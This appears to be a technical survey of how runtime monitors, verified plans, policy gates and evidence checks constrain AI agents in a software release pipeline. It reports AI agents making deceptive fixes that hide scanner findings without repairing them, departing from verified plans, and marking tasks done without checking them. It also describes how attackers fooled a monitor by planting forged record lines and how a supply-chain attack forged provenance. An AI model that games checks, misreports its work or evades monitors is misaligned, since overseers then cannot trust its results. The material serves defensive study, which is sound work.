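*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) applies a fixed sequence of checks to each repair. The scanner must be able to read the repaired file, the targeted finding must be gone, and no new kind of finding may appear. The system also measures the size of the edit but doesn't reject a repair for being large. If a repair fails, the model receives the scanner's output and can try twice more.

On 50 faulty Terraform files, 32% to 50% of single attempts passed all three gates, depending on the model and the prompt. With feedback, the rate rose to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, 70% for Llama 4 Maverick and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, a model that was supposed to encrypt a disk turned off the machine's public address instead. This looked like a sensible security improvement, but the gate rejected it because the finding remained. The next attempt encrypted the disk.

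These rates probably overstate how often the faults were really repaired. The same scanner gives the feedback and the final grade, so a deceptive fix counts as a success. All the gates also examine source files rather than plans. The gate against new findings may still catch some deceptive fixes by accident. In the tests by Alsaid and colleagues, 9 of Gemini's 10 deceptive fixes triggered a finding that the original file didn't have. But so did 10 of its 23 correct repairs of planted faults, so the gate would have rejected those too.

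When checks run in sequence, an organisation should interpret the refusals at each check in light of how many files passed the earlier ones. Jouini asked models to write Terraform files for 186 tasks, then checked whether the files were valid, whether Terraform could compute a plan, and whether the plan satisfied a policy. When GPT-4o could retry with feedback, its success rate rose from 70.4% to 84.4%, but policy failures also rose from 9 to 14 because more files reached the policy check. When the prompt also included the text of the policy, success reached 93.0% and policy failures fell to three, since many of the earlier failures had come from requirements the model had not been given.

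### Verifying an agent's plan before it starts

Terraform computes its own plan, but an agent that makes a series of tool calls has nothing comparable unless it writes one in a form that a program can check. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) requires this. A language model writes a plan in a small programming language, with steps, tool calls and conditions for each branch, and the automated prover Dafny checks the plan before the agent calls any tool.

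The prover relies on tool contracts. A contract says what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. A scanning tool, for example, might require the digest of an existing build and guarantee a result of "clean" or "not clean" for that digest. The policy consists of formulas about the whole series of calls. In this notation, the shop's rule about scans would be:

for every call *c* to promote, there is an earlier call *s* to scan with *s*.digest = *c*.digest and *s*.result = clean

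Suppose the plan is to scan build d, promote d if the result is clean, and otherwise stop. Dafny follows each path and tracks what must be true. After the scan, the contract guarantees a result for d. On the branch that leads to promotion, the branch condition ensures that the result is clean, so the formula holds. If the plan scanned one build and promoted another, the proof would fail, and the error would go back to the language model for another attempt. Dafny also checks that every call meets its tool's requirements and that the plan can't reach a step where no branch applies.

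The plans are short. With a library of procedures for common tasks, the median plan had eight steps, and 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed retries. Without the library, 38 of 60 passed. Soteria also rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier step. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study that model-checked plans for realistically long tasks, which can involve hundreds of actions.

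A verified plan did surprisingly little to prevent violations. He and colleagues added the parts of their system one by one on 50 airline-booking tasks and counted the violations:

| System | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan with ready-made procedures | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with a check before every call | 0 | 0 |

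The proof covers the plan, but the language model that carries out the plan can depart from it. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the gate, which checks every call before it runs. The gate's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the gate enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. They corrected some of those formulas and added others while reviewing the results.

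The plan may help more with finishing the task. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can see which steps remain and choose a permitted one. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation under Soteria, compared with 56% under the best alternative. The advantage depends on the model and the number of retries. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and a rule-based monitor without a plan averaged 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

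Soteria can respond to some departures from the plan. In a strict mode, it allows only the calls in the plan, but this also blocks harmless extra calls, such as looking up another booking. If a tool returns something that its contract rules out, Soteria stops the run because the proof relied on that contract. By then the tool has already acted, and stopping halfway can cause an outage, for example when a schema is changed but the promotion that should follow never happens.

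Other changes break no contract. If the canary's error rate jumps after the plan has read it, the promotion breaches R2 even though the earlier reading was accurate and the sequence of calls matches the verified plan. A digest prevents the equivalent problem with builds because a build's contents never change, but an error rate can change every second. The gate therefore has to read it again at the moment of promotion, and a monitor has to keep reading it while the new version spreads.

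## Monitoring sequences of actions as they happen

R3 requires an approval from the previous 24 hours, so a gate can't check it from the promotion request alone. Checking R3 requires a monitor that records earlier events and reads a clock. R4 is harder because it concerns a future rollback, and a record of past events can't show whether one will happen. A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can recognise a violation in time and has the means to prevent it.

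### What a monitor can enforce

A rule is a *safety property* if every violation shows in a finite trace and no later event can put it right. R1 is a safety property because promoting a vulnerable build breaks it permanently. A rule is a *liveness property* if no finite trace shows a violation, because later events could still satisfy the rule. "The pipeline eventually rolls back every failed canary" is a liveness property, because even after a week without a rollback, one could still happen.

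In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt the run it is watching can enforce only safety properties. When the monitor halts a run to stop it from breaking a rule, it has seen only a finite trace, so it would also halt every other run that starts the same way. Halting them all is correct only if they would all break the rule. In that case, the finite trace shows that the rule will be broken, which makes the rule a safety property.

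A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties, because it has to control the event that completes the violation. It can block a promotion, but it can't stop time from passing. This limitation affects R4, which is a safety property only because of its 10-minute limit.

| Rule | Type | When a violation shows | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (no critical vulnerabilities) | Safety | At the promotion | Power to refuse |
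| R3 (recent approval of schema changes) | Safety | At the promotion | Power to refuse, a record of approvals, a clock |
| R4 (rollback within 10 minutes) | Safety | When the 10 minutes run out | Power to start a rollback |
| R4 without its time limit | Liveness | Never | A deadline, which makes it a different rule |
| Equal treatment of two customers | Comparison of runs | Never in the trace of one run | Records of both runs |

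To see why the last rule is different, suppose the agent can switch off the new version for individual customers, and the shop requires it to treat customers with the same problem equally. In one run, a customer reports failed payments and the agent switches off the new version for them. In another, a second customer reports the same problem and the agent does nothing. Each run is acceptable on its own, so a monitor that reads one run at a time finds no violation. If the shop gives the monitor the records of both runs, it can flag the second decision. It still can't determine whether the agent would have helped the second customer under the first customer's name, because that run never took place.

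A monitor can enforce more if it can suppress or insert actions. The shop's gate already suppresses actions, since it can refuse one request and let the agent carry on. A monitor that can also insert actions can hold a request back and release it later. Suppose the shop wants a promotion to follow every schema change. A halting monitor can't enforce this, because it has to let the schema change through before it knows whether the promotion will come. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold the schema change until the gate has also allowed the promotion, then run the two together. But this works only if nothing depends on the schema change while it is held. Here the canary probably has to run on the new tables before anyone can judge it, so the monitor can't hold the schema change until the promotion is allowed.

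### R3 in temporal logic

Metric first-order temporal logic suits rules like R3. It is "temporal" because it has operators such as "always" and "once in the past", "metric" because those operators can carry time limits, and "first-order" because a rule can refer to data such as a build digest. In this logic, R3 becomes:

always, for every build *b*: promote(*b*) and changesSchema(*b*) → once[0, 24 hours] approve(*b*)

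The bracket after "once" means that the approval must lie between 0 and 24 hours in the past. The event approve(*b*) stands for an engineer's approval, so whatever writes the trace has to check who gave it. Here is the formula applied to a short trace with two builds, a4f0 and b913, which both change the schema:

| Hour | Event | Approval of that build in the past 24 hours | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
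| 0 | An engineer approves a4f0 | | |
| 20 | The agent asks to promote b913 | None | Violation |
| 25 | The agent asks to promote a4f0 | None, since the window now starts at hour 1 | Violation |
| 26 | An engineer approves a4f0 again | | |
| 27 | The agent asks to promote a4f0 | At hour 26 | Permitted |

The formula needs both parts of the condition. Without the time limit, the monitor would permit the promotion at hour 25. If the formula recorded approvals without the build, the monitor would permit b913 based on an approval for a4f0.

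The monitor needs little memory to do this. It stores the time of the latest approval for each build and can delete each entry after 24 hours, when it can no longer affect a verdict. R3 doesn't depend on later events, so the monitor can give its verdict as soon as the request arrives.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked a rule of the same form with MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic. The rule allowed a data export only if consent had been given in the previous 24 hours. MonPoly passed an export 12 hours after the consent, flagged one at 48 hours, and passed another 10 hours after a renewed consent. The example uses whole hours, which would be too coarse for the shop. If the shop's trace rounded times down to the hour, an approval at 00:00 and a promotion 24 hours and 59 minutes later would appear exactly 24 hours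 apart, and the monitor would permit the promotion.

Cedar doesn't store past requests, so another program would have to send it the age of the approval as a field. The shop could instead use Dogwood, an AWS extension of Cedar from August 2026. According to InfoQ (2026), Dogwood adds a second type of clause for conditions on sequences of actions, such as getting approval first or staying under a running total.

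### A rollback that nobody requests

R4 looks forwards:

always, for every build *b*: canaryFailed(*b*) → eventually[0, 10 minutes] rolledBack(*b*)

Suppose a canary fails at 14:00 while the agent is reading logs. The gate has no request to refuse, and at 14:10 the shop breaches R4. Halting the agent would make things worse by removing the only component that might have requested the rollback.

The shop therefore needs a monitor that can start a rollback itself, with its own credential. When the canary fails, the monitor sets a timer, which it cancels if a rollback finishes. The timer has to run out early enough for the monitor's own rollback to finish before the deadline. The live rollbacks by ARBITER, the repair system for Kubernetes, took about 80 seconds. At that speed, an eight-minute timer would leave 40 seconds to spare. The monitor, its timer and its credential become part of the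 trusted base.

### Replaying recorded attacks through a monitor

A formula's usefulness depends on the trace it is checked against. Kekatos and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by running MonPoly on agent records that other researchers had published. They didn't run any agents themselves. Most of the records came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the emails and files the agents read.

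Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, which they call obligations. Each one requires an approval before a certain type of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- turning off a protection
- making a payment
- sending data out
- changing a setting or operating a device

In GPT-4o runs, at least one obligation flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Blocking every flagged run would interrupt nearly a third of legitimate work, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the obligations only to choose runs for human review. The monitor flagged the final harmful action in 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection in which each attack builds up through harmless-looking steps.

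The monitor raised many false alarms because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o contained an explicit approval, so the condition "unless someone approved it" never applied. Each obligation therefore only checked the type of action, which a list of keywords could have done equally well. In banking tasks, where the agent's job is to make payments, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

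Better record-keeping alone would not have helped, because AgentDojo users never get a chance to approve anything. Each run has a single user message, at the start. To check that approvals aren't just hard to record, Kekatos and colleagues looked at τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires agents to ask before changing data. The user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 τ-bench runs. AgentDojo, STAC and a third collection also recorded no clock times, so none of them can be used to test a timed rule like R3. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own traces for the timed rules, so those results show what the logic can express but give no evidence of how well it works in practice.

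Translating tool calls into events introduced mistakes. The program recognised approvals by looking for certain letters in a tool's name, including "ack" for "acknowledge". This matched every tool with "slack" in its name, so inviting someone to Slack counted as an approval and silenced the monitor for the rest of the run. After Kekatos and colleagues fixed this and a similar error, the share of attacks flagged rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. Three separate monitoring engines, one with a computer-checked proof of its algorithm, had agreed on every STAC verdict. This is good evidence that they evaluated the formulas correctly, but all three would accept a false "approval" in the trace.

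### When an attacker writes the history

Rules that used more of the trace raised fewer false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule on payments with one that flags a payment only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's records. In the banking runs, this cut the false alarm rate from 44.0% to 24.0% and the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%. These false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but the change also reduced false alarms for most of the other models in the benchmark and increased them for none.

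The improved rule depends on a history that an attacker can partly write. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the text the agent had read, naming the attacker's account in the format of a bank record. The monitor then treated the attacker as a known recipient in 379 (94.0%) of the 403 runs it had previously flagged. A similar trick with email addresses worked in 99.0% of cases. The same details in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the program that built the trace picked up only details in the expected format.

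Their repair ties each fact to a lookup that the agent made. The monitor accepts a recipient as known only if such a lookup returned the name. The planted line answers no lookup, so the monitor ignores it. With the repair, the trick failed every time, and the rates for attacks and harmless runs stayed the same. The repair doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the tool that answers the lookup, or who can forge both the lookup and the answer.

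The two versions of the rule gave identical results on the original records, so an organisation that tests its monitor only on ordinary traffic could choose the vulnerable one without noticing. The shop could make the same mistake with R3 if its monitor looked for approvals in the text of pull requests, because anyone able to write "Approved by" there could fake one. The monitor should query the approval system itself and accept approvals only from the response.

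Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and when | timestamp, actor, session_id |
| What happened | tool, action, object, recipient |
| Where the information came from | source, trust_domain |
| Who allowed it | approval_id |
| What changed | state_before, state_after |

For R3, the shop would need to record the timestamp, the actor, the build digest as the object, and the approval's identifier. Its gate handles all of these when it decides on a promotion, so recording them adds little work.

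### Order, influence and time in two enforcement systems

Kekatos and colleagues only replayed old runs. Two other systems use the history to block actions while an agent is working, each with a different definition of history.

FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language from database research that can follow these arrows through any number of steps, and checking a rule always produces a verdict. A rule can therefore distinguish an event that could have affected an action from one that merely came before it. This matters when several agents work at once, because an approval in one agent's session shouldn't cover another agent.

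In one test of FORGE, a coding agent could push code to a shared repository only after security scans had covered every recent edit. The agent added a search page whose code let visitors insert their own database commands. The unit tests passed, but FORGE blocked the agent's push because no scan had followed the edit, and identified the scan to run. The scan found the fault, the agent fixed it and scanned again, and the push went through. Scans run before the edit would not have satisfied the rule, which requires the edit to be part of the scan's history.

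*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-C, which keeps a simpler record, an ordered list of one agent's tool calls. Its rules can require one call to come before or after another, and can compare the calls' details. While the model is writing a tool call, a solver checks whether the list could still end up satisfying every rule if that call were added. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. An open model can resume from the start of the call, but a commercial model has to answer the whole prompt again.

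| | FORGE | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| History | Events that may have influenced the action, across several agents | One agent's earlier tool calls, in order |
| Clock time | No built-in operator, so authors must compare timestamps by hand | None, since time means the number of steps |
| Duties after an action | Can only block other actions until the agent complies | "After" rules |
| Guarantee | An action that the rules deny never runs | Every call keeps the trace compliant, and a run that ends normally satisfies every rule |
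| Main assumptions | Complete mediation; an accurate record of events and influences | No other process changes the tools' data |

Neither system can express R3 as directly as metric temporal logic can. Agent-C lets developers supply functions that read a tool's current data, so the shop could write one that returns "true" if an approval is less than 24 hours old. The solver's result would then depend on that function being correct.

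The "after" rules in Agent-C are also examples of liveness properties. A rule could require the agent to end every canary it starts. An agent that keeps postponing the end never breaks the rule, because it could still comply at the next step. If the agent tries to finish its work with a canary still running, Agent-C marks the run as an error but doesn't end the canary, so R4 would need a component that does.

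The assumption about tools' data fits software delivery poorly because builds and error rates can change between the solver's check and the action.

Kamath and colleagues report that agents using Agent-C followed the policy in 100% of runs on customer-service tasks. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of retail runs and 70% of airline-booking runs. The perfect score was expected given their theorem, so it mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The increase in the share of retail tasks that Claude completed within the policy, from 76.5% to 80.5%, is more informative. FORGE produced the same kind of gain on a later version of the benchmark, from 74.7% to 81.5% of airline tasks on average, though one of the three models did slightly worse.

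Stricter rules can also stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a FORGE policy that checks where the details of each action came from cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

### Inferring what a command did

FORGE and Agent-C both depend on correctly identifying what a tool call does. In the delivery example, FORGE identified a push by finding "git push" in the text of a command. If the agent instead pushed the code by running a script called "finish.sh", the command would not contain those words, so the rule would probably miss the push.

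*Tether* (November 2026) deals with this problem by running the command first and judging the effects. Each command goes through four steps:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request before it leaves the machine.
2. It records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or contact another computer.
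3. It translates these into a small set of abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks each one against the policy.
4. If the policy permits everything, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the network requests. Otherwise it throws the copy away.

Tether keeps a label for each file, such as "public" or "sensitive", from one command to the next. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential list of servers over that report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the copy passed the "sensitive" label on to the report. It would still refuse the second upload if the agent had first moved the list through ten temporary files.

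System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not which bytes it carried from one to the other. Therefore, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether gives the second file the label of the first, even if their contents are unrelated. This avoids missing a leak but causes some false alarms.

The policy is a Lean program, so the proofs apply to the same rules that run. For their main policy of 24 rules, the researchers proved seven invariants over traces of any length. One is that an agent that starts without secret data never receives any. Another is that an agent can't gain administrator rights after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs don't cover the translation of system calls into abstract actions, which the researchers tested with random sequences of file operations and with an AI agent that tried to get past the monitor. Early versions missed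 some ways of moving data, including hard links, which give one file a second name. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out further gaps.

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding and system administration. They counted a run as in scope if Tether could trace all of its actions and had a model of what they meant:

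| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

For comparison, Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor that uses a language model, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. Given the same policy in writing, it blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs, below Tether's combined 4.7%, but it caught only 89.2% of the harmful ones.

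Most of Tether's false alarms came from unrequested edits to protected files, often while the agent was installing software. Others came from commands that search every file in a directory and so open the secret ones too. False-alarm rates may be higher on unfamiliar tasks, because the researchers refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless runs. Even a 5% rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that catches every attack still raises about 50 false alarms for each real one.

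Much of both benchmarks was out of scope. An estimated 28.2% of the remaining runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena would need a judgement about content, because an agent that adds a harmful line to a file it is allowed to edit makes the same system calls as one that adds a useful line. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved databases or background processes. Tether can detect and block these, but it can't follow what happens to the data inside them.

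That makes Tether better suited to writing and testing code than to releasing it. A deployment starts processes that keep running, and the schema changes in R3 are database operations. Promotion also involves a request to another system, such as a cloud provider. Tether can hold that request at its proxy, but a disposable copy on the agent's machine can't show how 100% of the traffic will affect the payments service.

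## Whether the evidence behind a decision is true

A gate that allows a promotion under R1 has confirmed only that a scan report lists no critical vulnerabilities, and the build may still have some. The argument for a check around the agent therefore depends on the gate's facts being true. At the payments service, those facts come from tests, scanners, engineers and the canary's measurements. For each fact, it matters who produces it, who could alter it and how often it is wrong.

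### Test results

A test result is weak evidence about a build if the agent edited the code after the test ran. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often coding agents leave edits unchecked. They analysed 45 sessions from April to October 2026 in which one developer worked with the agent in VS Code, and split them into episodes, each running from one of the developer's prompts to the next. In an estimated 23.4% of the 893 episodes that changed code, no check of any kind followed the last edit. The agent also kept to-do lists. It marked 322 items complete after an edit, and 57.8% of them had no check between the edit and the mark.

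The first figure depends heavily on what counts as a check. Khan and K S used a program to classify the agent's actions. Its first version gave an unverified share of 42.1% because it missed informal checks, such as importing a module to see whether it loads. The fourth version gave 25.1%. Correcting for mistakes the first author found in two samples of 30 episodes gave 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The first author was also the developer, so the data cover one person's work with one product. Some of the unverified code was probably checked in a later episode, but the program also counted checks that ran and failed as verification. Only 4.5% of all checks were formal tests, and the agent more often just ran the program it had changed.

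The shop doesn't have to rely on the agent for test results. Its own test runner can test the finished build and file the result under the build digest, which shows when the tests ran and on which build, but not whether the tests are any good. If an agent misreads a request and rounds refunds up instead of down, it will probably write a test that expects them to be rounded up, and the test will pass. A reviewer can run a new test on the old code, where a test for a bug fix should fail, but this won't expose a misunderstanding that the code and the test share. Exposing it takes a test from someone else, such as one from the set that the platform team owns.

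Retries can also hide a real fault. Suppose a timing bug charges some customers twice and makes a test fail on 80% of runs. With a single run, the bug gets through 20% of the time. If the agent may rerun a failed test three times and the pipeline accepts any pass, the build stops only when all four runs fail. That happens 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the bug gets through 59% of the time. Reruns help with flaky tests, since a sound build that fails 2% of runs by chance will almost never fail four in a row. A final "pass" looks the same in both cases, so the gate needs the result of every attempt.

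### Vulnerability scans

Even with a current catalogue, a scanner can miss a vulnerability because nobody has published it yet, or because a developer copied a library's code into the project without declaring it. R1 covers only known vulnerabilities, so an unpublished one doesn't breach the rule, though it can still harm customers.

The scanned code may also differ from the code that runs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between its source and its users, notes that code can change after a scan, by accident or through a compromised account. The shop's gate guards against this by matching digests. It must also protect the scanner's settings, because many scanners read a list of findings to ignore from a file in the project. An agent that can edit this file can hide a finding without changing the vulnerable library. The deceptive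 fixes in TerraProbe also showed that a finding can disappear even when the problem has not been fixed.

It is hard to know how often scanners miss something, because a miss looks like a clean result until somebody discovers the vulnerability. The shop could rescan last year's builds with today's catalogue and compare the reports. That would give a minimum count of the vulnerabilities that were present but not yet listed, and it would also find libraries that the scanner could not recognise last year but can now.

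### Approvals

Ji and colleagues cite the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, a figure from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These figures show that users rarely refuse requests, but not how often users make the wrong decision. A 97% approval rate could mean that users refuse exactly the 3% of requests that are dangerous, or that they refuse 3% at random and approve almost all the dangerous ones. To find out which, somebody has to plant requests that should be refused.

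Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which the company was about to make the default for many users, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than engineers at work because they weren't protecting their own code, and Anthropic had an interest in results that favored its classifier. Even so, the result is much better evidence of inattention than the rate at which people approve prompts.

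Approval under R3 differs from a permission prompt because an engineer approves one schema change in one build, perhaps a few times a month. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, which suggests that they read larger and rarer requests more closely, though a rejection rate doesn't measure accuracy either. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

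The classifier's mistakes are relevant to R3. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. The shop should therefore record what the engineer saw when approving a change, and bind the approval to that change as well as to the build. It could also occasionally add a harmful schema change to the approval queue, blocked from running, and count how many engineers approve it.

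### Telemetry

The canary's error rate often comes from the program under test, so a new version that crashes before it can send an error message appears to have no errors. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) explains how Netflix partly avoids this problem by counting successes. Its client application sends an event whenever a title starts playing, and a drop in these events reveals unreported failures. The shop could also count failed payments at the server that distributes requests, since that server doesn't depend on the new build.

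Data can also disappear during processing. In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, Lindon and Malek (2020) mention an experiment in which the processing software mistakenly removed some users of the new version, and a user's results affected the chance of removal. They recommend comparing the number of users recorded for each version with the number expected.

Suppose the shop sends 5% of 200,000 requests to the canary. It should find about 10,000 records, give or take 200. If it finds only 9,500, with an error rate of 0.5%, about 500 requests are missing from the records. If all of those timed out, the true error rate is about 5.5%, and the canary breaches R2 even though its dashboard matches the old version's.

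### Error rates from samples

Complete telemetry still leaves a problem with R2, because the rule is about true error rates:

true error rate of the canary − true error rate of the old version ≤ 2 percentage points

The gate sees only a sample of requests. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the old version has served so much traffic that the shop knows its rate to be 0.5%. The limit for the canary is then 2.5%, and the obvious gate allows a promotion if at most 25 of 1,000 canary requests fail. This gate can go wrong in two ways:

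| True error rate of the canary | Mistake | Chance with 1,000 requests | Chance with 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0%, which satisfies R2 | False alarm: the gate refuses the promotion | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 3.0%, which breaches R2 | Miss: the gate allows the promotion | 20% | Under 0.2% |

Sampling more requests makes the check more reliable, except when the true rate is very close to the limit. A canary whose true rate is exactly at the 2.5% limit passes about half the time, however large the sample.

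The shop can make one mistake less often by making the other more often. If it allows a promotion only when at most 16 of the 1,000 requests fail, any canary whose true failure rate is over the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing. But this stricter gate refuses the canary with a true rate of 2.0% about 78% of the time. A canary as reliable as the old version would still almost always pass. R2 doesn't specify which mistake is worse, so somebody has to decide that before the gate can enforce R2.

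Small samples are especially misleading when they contain no errors, because a regression may still be present. A canary with a true error rate of 3% handles 100 requests without a failure about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

### Looking more than once

An agent watching a canary may check it every minute rather than wait for one final count, and each check is another chance to be misled. Suppose the agent requests promotion after every 1,000 new requests, and the gate evaluates only those requests. The canary with a true rate of 3% has a 20% chance of passing each time, so it has about a 90% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

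Adding up the data instead of starting afresh reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Take a standard test for a difference between the two versions with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and apply it after each of ten equal batches. If the versions are in fact equally good, write X₁, X₂, … for the difference seen in each batch, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test after batch *k* uses

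Zₖ = (X₁ + … + Xₖ) / √k

and raises an alarm if Zₖ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Any single look has a 5% chance of doing so. Ten independent looks would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but these looks share most of their data, so they tend to agree. The actual figure is about 19%.

Medical statisticians worked this out decades ago, because stopping a drug trial early raises the same question. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe a two-page note that gave doctors the result for ten looks and a remedy, which was to lower the threshold for each look from 5% to 1.07%. This remedy requires fixing the number of looks in advance, but an agent decides how many to take as it goes. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* reports that with a constant 5% threshold,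 the false-alarm rate reaches 37% after 100 looks and approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

Netflix had this problem before it involved any agents. Lindon and colleagues saw developers rerun one-time tests on their canaries in the hope of catching regressions early, so they built a test that anyone can consult at any time. An ordinary test promises that, for each sample size *n* chosen in advance, a release with no regression triggers an alarm with a probability of at most α. Theirs makes a stronger promise:

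P(the test raises an alarm at some *n*) ≤ α, if there is no regression

This covers every look together, including looks that somebody decides on after seeing the data. Statisticians call such tests *anytime-valid*.

The Netflix test estimates the whole distribution of a measurement, such as the delay before a film starts, for each version and draws a band of uncertainty around each estimate. It raises an alarm when the bands separate. Comparing whole distributions catches a version that is fine on average but very slow for a few people. The bands have to be wider than those of a one-time test to stay valid at every sample size at once. By the paper's formulas, a 95% band after 1,000 observations extends 8.7 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 4.3 for the one-time test.

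The test still detects large regressions quickly. It took 11 seconds to catch a bug that stopped playback on several types of device, and 65 seconds to catch an increase in the starting delay. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Lindon and colleagues also simulated 100 canaries with no regression and tested each one after every pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, and the anytime-valid test raised none.

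For error counts, the test by Lindon and Malek is simpler, and it works like a bet. Suppose both versions receive equal traffic. If they are equally reliable, the next error is as likely to come from one as from the other. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each error's source, learning from the errors so far. After *a* errors from the canary and *b* from the old version, with *n* = *a* + *b*, the stake is

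2ⁿ · a! · b! / (n + 1)!

If the versions are equally reliable, the bets are fair and the stake's average stays at 1. Since the stake also can't go below zero, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm at 20 keeps the total chance of a false alarm to 5%. If the first seven errors all come from the canary, the stake is 16. An eighth canary error raises it to 28 and sets off the alarm.

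Busy periods don't distort this test, because they affect both versions alike. But the test assumes that errors occur independently, which is false if one customer's phone retries the same payment forty times.

Under either guarantee, a release can be unsafe even though the test has raised no alarm. The anytime-valid tests will eventually detect any lasting difference, but possibly only after the promotion. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a separate rule that accepts a release only once the upper end of the uncertainty range is below a tolerance chosen by the developer. For R2 the tolerance would be 2 percentage points. Even if both versions show identical error rates, their general formula needs about 82,000 requests to each version to confirm with 95% confidence that the difference is within that tolerance. At five requests a second, that takes more than four hours. A method that takes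 advantage of how rare errors are would need far fewer requests.

For R2, the shop's gate should therefore refuse the promotion when the whole range of plausible differences lies above 2 points, allow it when the whole range lies below 2 points, and otherwise wait for more data. An agent then gains nothing by asking every minute.

### What a signature proves

Test results, scan results and approvals reach the gate as messages, which somebody could forge or alter on the way. An *attestation* is a signed statement about a particular build, identified by its digest. The in-toto project defines a common format for such statements, and SLSA defines one for *provenance*, which records the source code and the build system that a package came from. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the signing key made this exact statement about this build, but not that the statement is true or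 that the signer was supposed to have the key.

Attackers demonstrated the difference on 11 May 2026, when they published 84 malicious packages under the name of the software project TanStack, all with valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how they did it:

1. They proposed a change to the project. A badly configured workflow ran their code with the project's own privileges before anyone had accepted it.
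2. That code planted files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the files, which copied its identity token out of memory and used it to publish the packages.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a gate that required all three would have accepted every package. The workflow runs had failed because a test step caught a problem, but the tools that check provenance don't normally check whether a run succeeded.

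Stricter build systems block this route. At SLSA's Build Level 3, one build can't plant files for another or access the signing key. Some reports said that the TanStack packages had attestations of this level, but the system that built them didn't meet its requirements. Level 3 doesn't cover whether the source code is safe. If a build gives identical output each time, an independent party can add to the evidence by building the same source on separate machines and comparing the results.

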